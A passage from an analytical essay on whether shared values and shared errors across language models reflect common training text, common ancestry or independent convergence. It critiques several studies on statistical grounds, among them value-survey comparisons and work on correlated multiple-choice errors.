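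Differences within families are also hard to interpret, because models can share a family name without one being descended from the other. The two Llama models had 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek 2.5 and DeepSeek 3 differ greatly in size, so neither pair is simply a model and its fine-tune. The IBM pair is more informative because IBM made Granite 3.2 8B by further training its earlier Granite 3 models. The average strength of the opinions still rose from 0.47 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, so related models can evidently come to express quite different opinions within a few months.

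In all four families, the newer model was more progressive and more collectivist than the older one. This could be parallel evolution under a common pressure, or the developers could all have added similar new data. The comparison covers only four pairs, and the newer Llama model is also more than 20 times larger than the older one.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They scored both groups on ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, security and tradition, using answers to 150,000 queries for each model. They also sorted the respondents into five types. Most of the leading models were nearest to the rarest type, which made up 10.5% of respondents and put unusual weight on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude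 that advanced models converge on a narrow set of values at the edge of the human range. They attribute this to pretraining text and preference training, which they think amplify whatever people describe most positively.

The evidence that models differ from people is fairly strong. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were further than that from even the country they most resembled. The evidence that the models are close to each other is weaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from the human average and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was 0.536 from it, so the two models must be at least 0.969 apart, the difference between those distances. That is nearly twice the average distance between people, which Zhang and colleagues give as 0.527. The paper's map reduces ten dimensions to two with a method that preserves neighbours better than distances, so the tight cluster of models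 it shows may not reflect how far apart they are.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the population of any country. This is not very surprising, because a model that answers repeatedly is more like one person surveyed many times than like a nation, and one person's answers would probably also vary less than a nation's.

### Different developers and separate origins

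Agreement between models from different companies may not be independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues list 12 leading models that they class as closed. Nine of these are nearest to the rare human type, and six of the nine are GPT models.

| Developer | Models listed | Nearest to the rare type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 |
| Moonshot AI | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 1 | 0 |
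| ByteDance | 1 | 0 |

If we count developers instead of models, only three of the six are clearly in the group, and Anthropic's models are split. This is Galton's problem again. The three developers might even represent fewer than three origins if DeepSeek and Moonshot trained on American rivals' output, as they have been accused of doing, and that training affected their models' values.

Models from different companies can be much more closely connected than the public knows. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. One of its datasets was HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,000. They chose the same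 wrong answer on 99.87% of these and differed on about four.

Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between Google's and Writer's models. For comparison, they report 97% agreement between one of Meta's vision models and a language model from the family it was probably built on. The Google and Writer models match too closely for separate training to be a plausible explanation. They might share weights, one company might have been running the other's model, or somebody might have recorded one model's answers under both names. A survey that treated them as two developers with the same opinion would count one set of answers twice.

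That pair is exceptional, but most pairs gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On HELM, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guessing. On a leaderboard of 349 open models run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how much of this agreement was associated with particular features of the models. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where they had no consistent information about architecture, a shared company added only 2.2 points to the average of about 60%. Choosing two models from different companies therefore did little to make their mistakes independent.

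These estimates describe associations, not causes. The architecture label is also only a rough guide to weight descent, since separately trained models can share a design. The 21 Llama-style models that Zhu and colleagues tested had six separate origins. But the regression shows that even crude information about ancestry is useful.

Research on models' internal workings often makes a stronger claim of independence. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare 44 "independently trained" models of language and images. They use the term to mean that the models had different architectures, training objectives, optimization methods and ways of selecting data. They concede in an appendix that "complete independence of training data is unattainable" for models of this size. Most of their language models drew on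 overlapping collections that include Common Crawl, GitHub, books and Wikipedia.

If models with different designs represent the world in similar ways, no single design can explain the similarity. If five companies' models agree and none learned from a rival's output, a quirk of one company's post-training is unlikely to explain the agreement. But the agreement could still come from a fluke in the training text they share.

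### Shared text and inheritance

The opposite mistake is to assume that a trait shared by models with similar training text must come from that text. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) makes this kind of inference from four models' knowledge of writing systems. He asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether it is written from right to left and whether it has a religious use, then compared their answers with a database he had built earlier.

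For each question, Fukui measured how often a model wrongly answered yes and subtracted the rate he would expect from guessing. If 30% of scripts have some feature, a model that guesses yes 30% of the time will wrongly attribute it to 30% of the scripts that lack it. A model that wrongly attributes it to 50% of those scripts has a deviation of 20 percentage points. Across the ten questions, the average rank correlation between two models' deviations was 0.907. Since the models come from competing companies, he concludes that the bias must lie in the web text they learn from.

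That correlation is less impressive than it looks because Fukui subtracts the same ten numbers, the database's expected rates for each question, from every model's results. This can make unrelated models look alike, as in the following example with two imaginary models and three features.

| Scripts with the feature | Wrong yes, model A | Wrong yes, model B | Deviation of A | Deviation of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
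| 10% | 12% | 8% | +2 | −2 |
| 50% | 8% | 12% | −42 | −38 |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | −80 | −80 |

The models' error rates are in exactly opposite orders (a rank correlation of −1), but after the subtraction their deviations are in the same order (+1). Fukui reports that the raw error rates agreed less well than the deviations, as one would expect if the subtraction produced part of the correlation. When he compared the models' accuracy on each of the 300 scripts, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.58.

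The 172 questions out of 3,000 that all four models got wrong are better evidence. If each model's errors had fallen at random, all four would have missed only five or six of the same questions. But even people who have never met tend to miss the same questions, because some questions are harder than others and some official answers are doubtful. Almost 44% of the shared errors were about religious use, where Fukui acknowledges that historians could reasonably disagree with his database. Excluding those leaves 97 shared errors, still far more than random errors would produce.

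Common training text could plausibly explain many of the 97 errors in at least two ways. Web pages may contain the same false claim about a script, in which case the models inherited the error. Or no page may mention the point, but a model trained on descriptions of hundreds of scripts with some feature might wrongly generalize it to an obscure script, and four capable models could do so independently. Distinguishing these explanations would require searching the training text for the false claims. A researcher who attributes a shared value to common text also has to search that text, and show that it expresses the value more often than its opposite.

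Similarities in arbitrary details can help distinguish homology from convergence. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues compared many models' answers to open-ended requests. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most answers compared time to either a river or, less often, a weaver. The researchers could not determine why models from different developers were so alike, but they suggested shared data or contamination by text that other models had written.

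The weaver metaphor is better evidence than the river metaphor. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model could have learned the comparison from any large collection of human writing. Comparing time to a weaver is less obvious, and nothing about time requires it. If the comparison were rare in text from before 2022 and common afterwards, models would most likely have learned it from other models.

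Some similarity seems to arise without much shared training data. Shang and colleagues rotated one model's internal space to match another's, then tested whether the step from one item to another has the same direction in both. Their measure is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for untrained networks. Pairs of language models averaged 0.73. Llama 3 8B and DINO, a vision model that learns from images without captions, scored 0.306, almost the same as the 0.311 for Llama and CLIP, which does learn from captioned images. Llama and DINO presumably became somewhat alike through convergence, because photographs and sentences describe the same world.

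The result also suggests how much similarity to expect from convergence alone. The similarity between Llama and DINO is less than half the average between language models, although some of the gap must be due to the difference between images and text. No comparable test exists for values, because an image model can't answer questions such as what doctors should tell their patients, and every model that can answer them learned from human writing.

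### Similarity that rises with capability

The trend in *Utility Engineering* is the most important argument for convergence. If models' values become more alike as the models become more capable, perhaps intelligence or competent training leads to particular values, and still more capable systems will share them. Kim and colleagues found a similar trend in mistakes. Their regression for HELM predicts that two models will choose the same wrong answer about 52% of the time if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and about 74% of the time if both are one standard deviation above. In concurrent work, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

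Some of the trend in mistakes probably comes from the questions. Some of the official answers in MMLU, which both leaderboards drew on, are wrong. If 5 official answers in a set of 100 are wrong, two models that know all the true answers will each score 95% and agree on all five supposed errors. Kim and colleagues raise a related possibility, that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others and accurate models prefer them. In both cases the models agree because each has learned something about the subject. People who believe that moral questions also have right answers, and that intelligence helps to find them, might expect models' values to become more similar for the same reason. A rise in similarity can't confirm this, because it has several more ordinary explanations.

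One is that weak models answer inconsistently. Random variation in the answers hides whatever similarity there is, according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the correlation between two measurements of the same model. Suppose the true correlation between any two models' values is 0.8. The observed correlation will be 0.4 for two weak models that each have a reliability of 0.5, and 0.76 for two strong models that each have a reliability of 0.95. Values would appear to converge as models get stronger, even though the true correlation stayed the same. This is a concern for *Utility Engineering* because its other main finding was that more capable models have more coherent preferences, which probably makes their values easier to measure reliably. A researcher can correct for this by measuring every model twice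 to estimate its reliability, then dividing each observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities.

Even after that correction, stronger models may share more of their training text. Capable models are mostly recent, and recent models were trained on web text that contains far more chatbot output than the web did in 2021. Their developers also use other models to write and rate training data. Stronger models could therefore be more similar because they are more closely related.

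Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, provide some relevant evidence, though about grammar rather than values. They measured how much features such as the type of relative clause affected the distances between a model's representations of different sentences. They called the resulting profile the model's linguistic signature. The current version of the study covers 43 models from 10 families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters.

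Release date best predicted whether two models had similar signatures, followed by family. Parameter count, amount of training text and number of layers were weaker predictors, and architecture class, such as Transformer or recurrent network, contributed little. If size made models alike, parameter count should have been a better predictor. Jalouzot and colleagues conclude that convergence is partial and depends on family and generation, so larger models do not simply approach one common endpoint.

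The result for release date is ambiguous, however. The paper uses release date as a stand-in for everything that changed in language models over the period, including architecture details, computing power and types of training data. Capability and shared data both increase with release date, so it can't separate their effects. One of the paper's examples does favour shared data. A middle layer of Pythia 6.9B, a Transformer, had a signature close to that of a layer in Mamba 790M, a much smaller model with a different architecture. It was far from that of a layer in Qwen3 4B, a Transformer of more similar size. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, so their similarity is weak evidence of convergence between different designs.

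Capability could also make models inherit more faithfully from the same text. In a simple model of this, each finished model's leaning on a question is the leaning of its training text multiplied by a fidelity f, plus an unrelated remainder. If r is the correlation between the leanings of the two models' texts, and all the leanings are on a standard scale, then

correlation between the models = f² × r

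Suppose f is 0.6 and r is 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.18. If r rises to 0.9 because the developers now use more of the same text, the correlation rises to 0.32. If r stays at 0.5 and f rises to 0.9 because better models learn their text more accurately, the correlation rises to about 0.41. Neither change involves any pressure toward a particular value.

Fehlauer and colleagues' Pythia runs are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. The larger models became more alike during training than the smaller ones did, and greater overlap in training data can't explain this, because every size was trained on the same data. The larger models may have converged independently on the same solutions, or they may just have learned the common text better.

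The explanations make different predictions about models trained on texts that lean in unrelated directions, where r is 0. Inheritance predicts no correlation between such models, however capable they are, so the case for convergence would be much stronger if their similarity still rose with capability. Nobody can make r exactly 0 for models that learn from human writing, because people everywhere share some opinions. But researchers could train models of several sizes on separate collections of text and check whether the larger ones agreed more than the overlap in their texts would predict.

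A cheaper test would measure existing models before and after post-training. Suppose that two companies' base models are 0.9 apart on Zhang and colleagues' scale and the finished assistants are 0.4 apart. Post-training has then brought them closer together, and researchers would next need to find out whether one company copied from the other. If the base models were already 0.4 apart, post-training did not create the agreement.

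Zhang and colleagues made some of the measurements this requires by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of several open models. They found that tuning made each model's answers more concentrated but did not always move them in the same direction. Tuning moved Qwen's values almost directly toward the human average, but moved those of earlier Llama models in a very different direction. This is some evidence against a single pressure that acts on every developer's models in the same way. But the study measured each change relative to people. To test for convergence, it would need to measure whether the tuned models were closer to one another than their base models had been.
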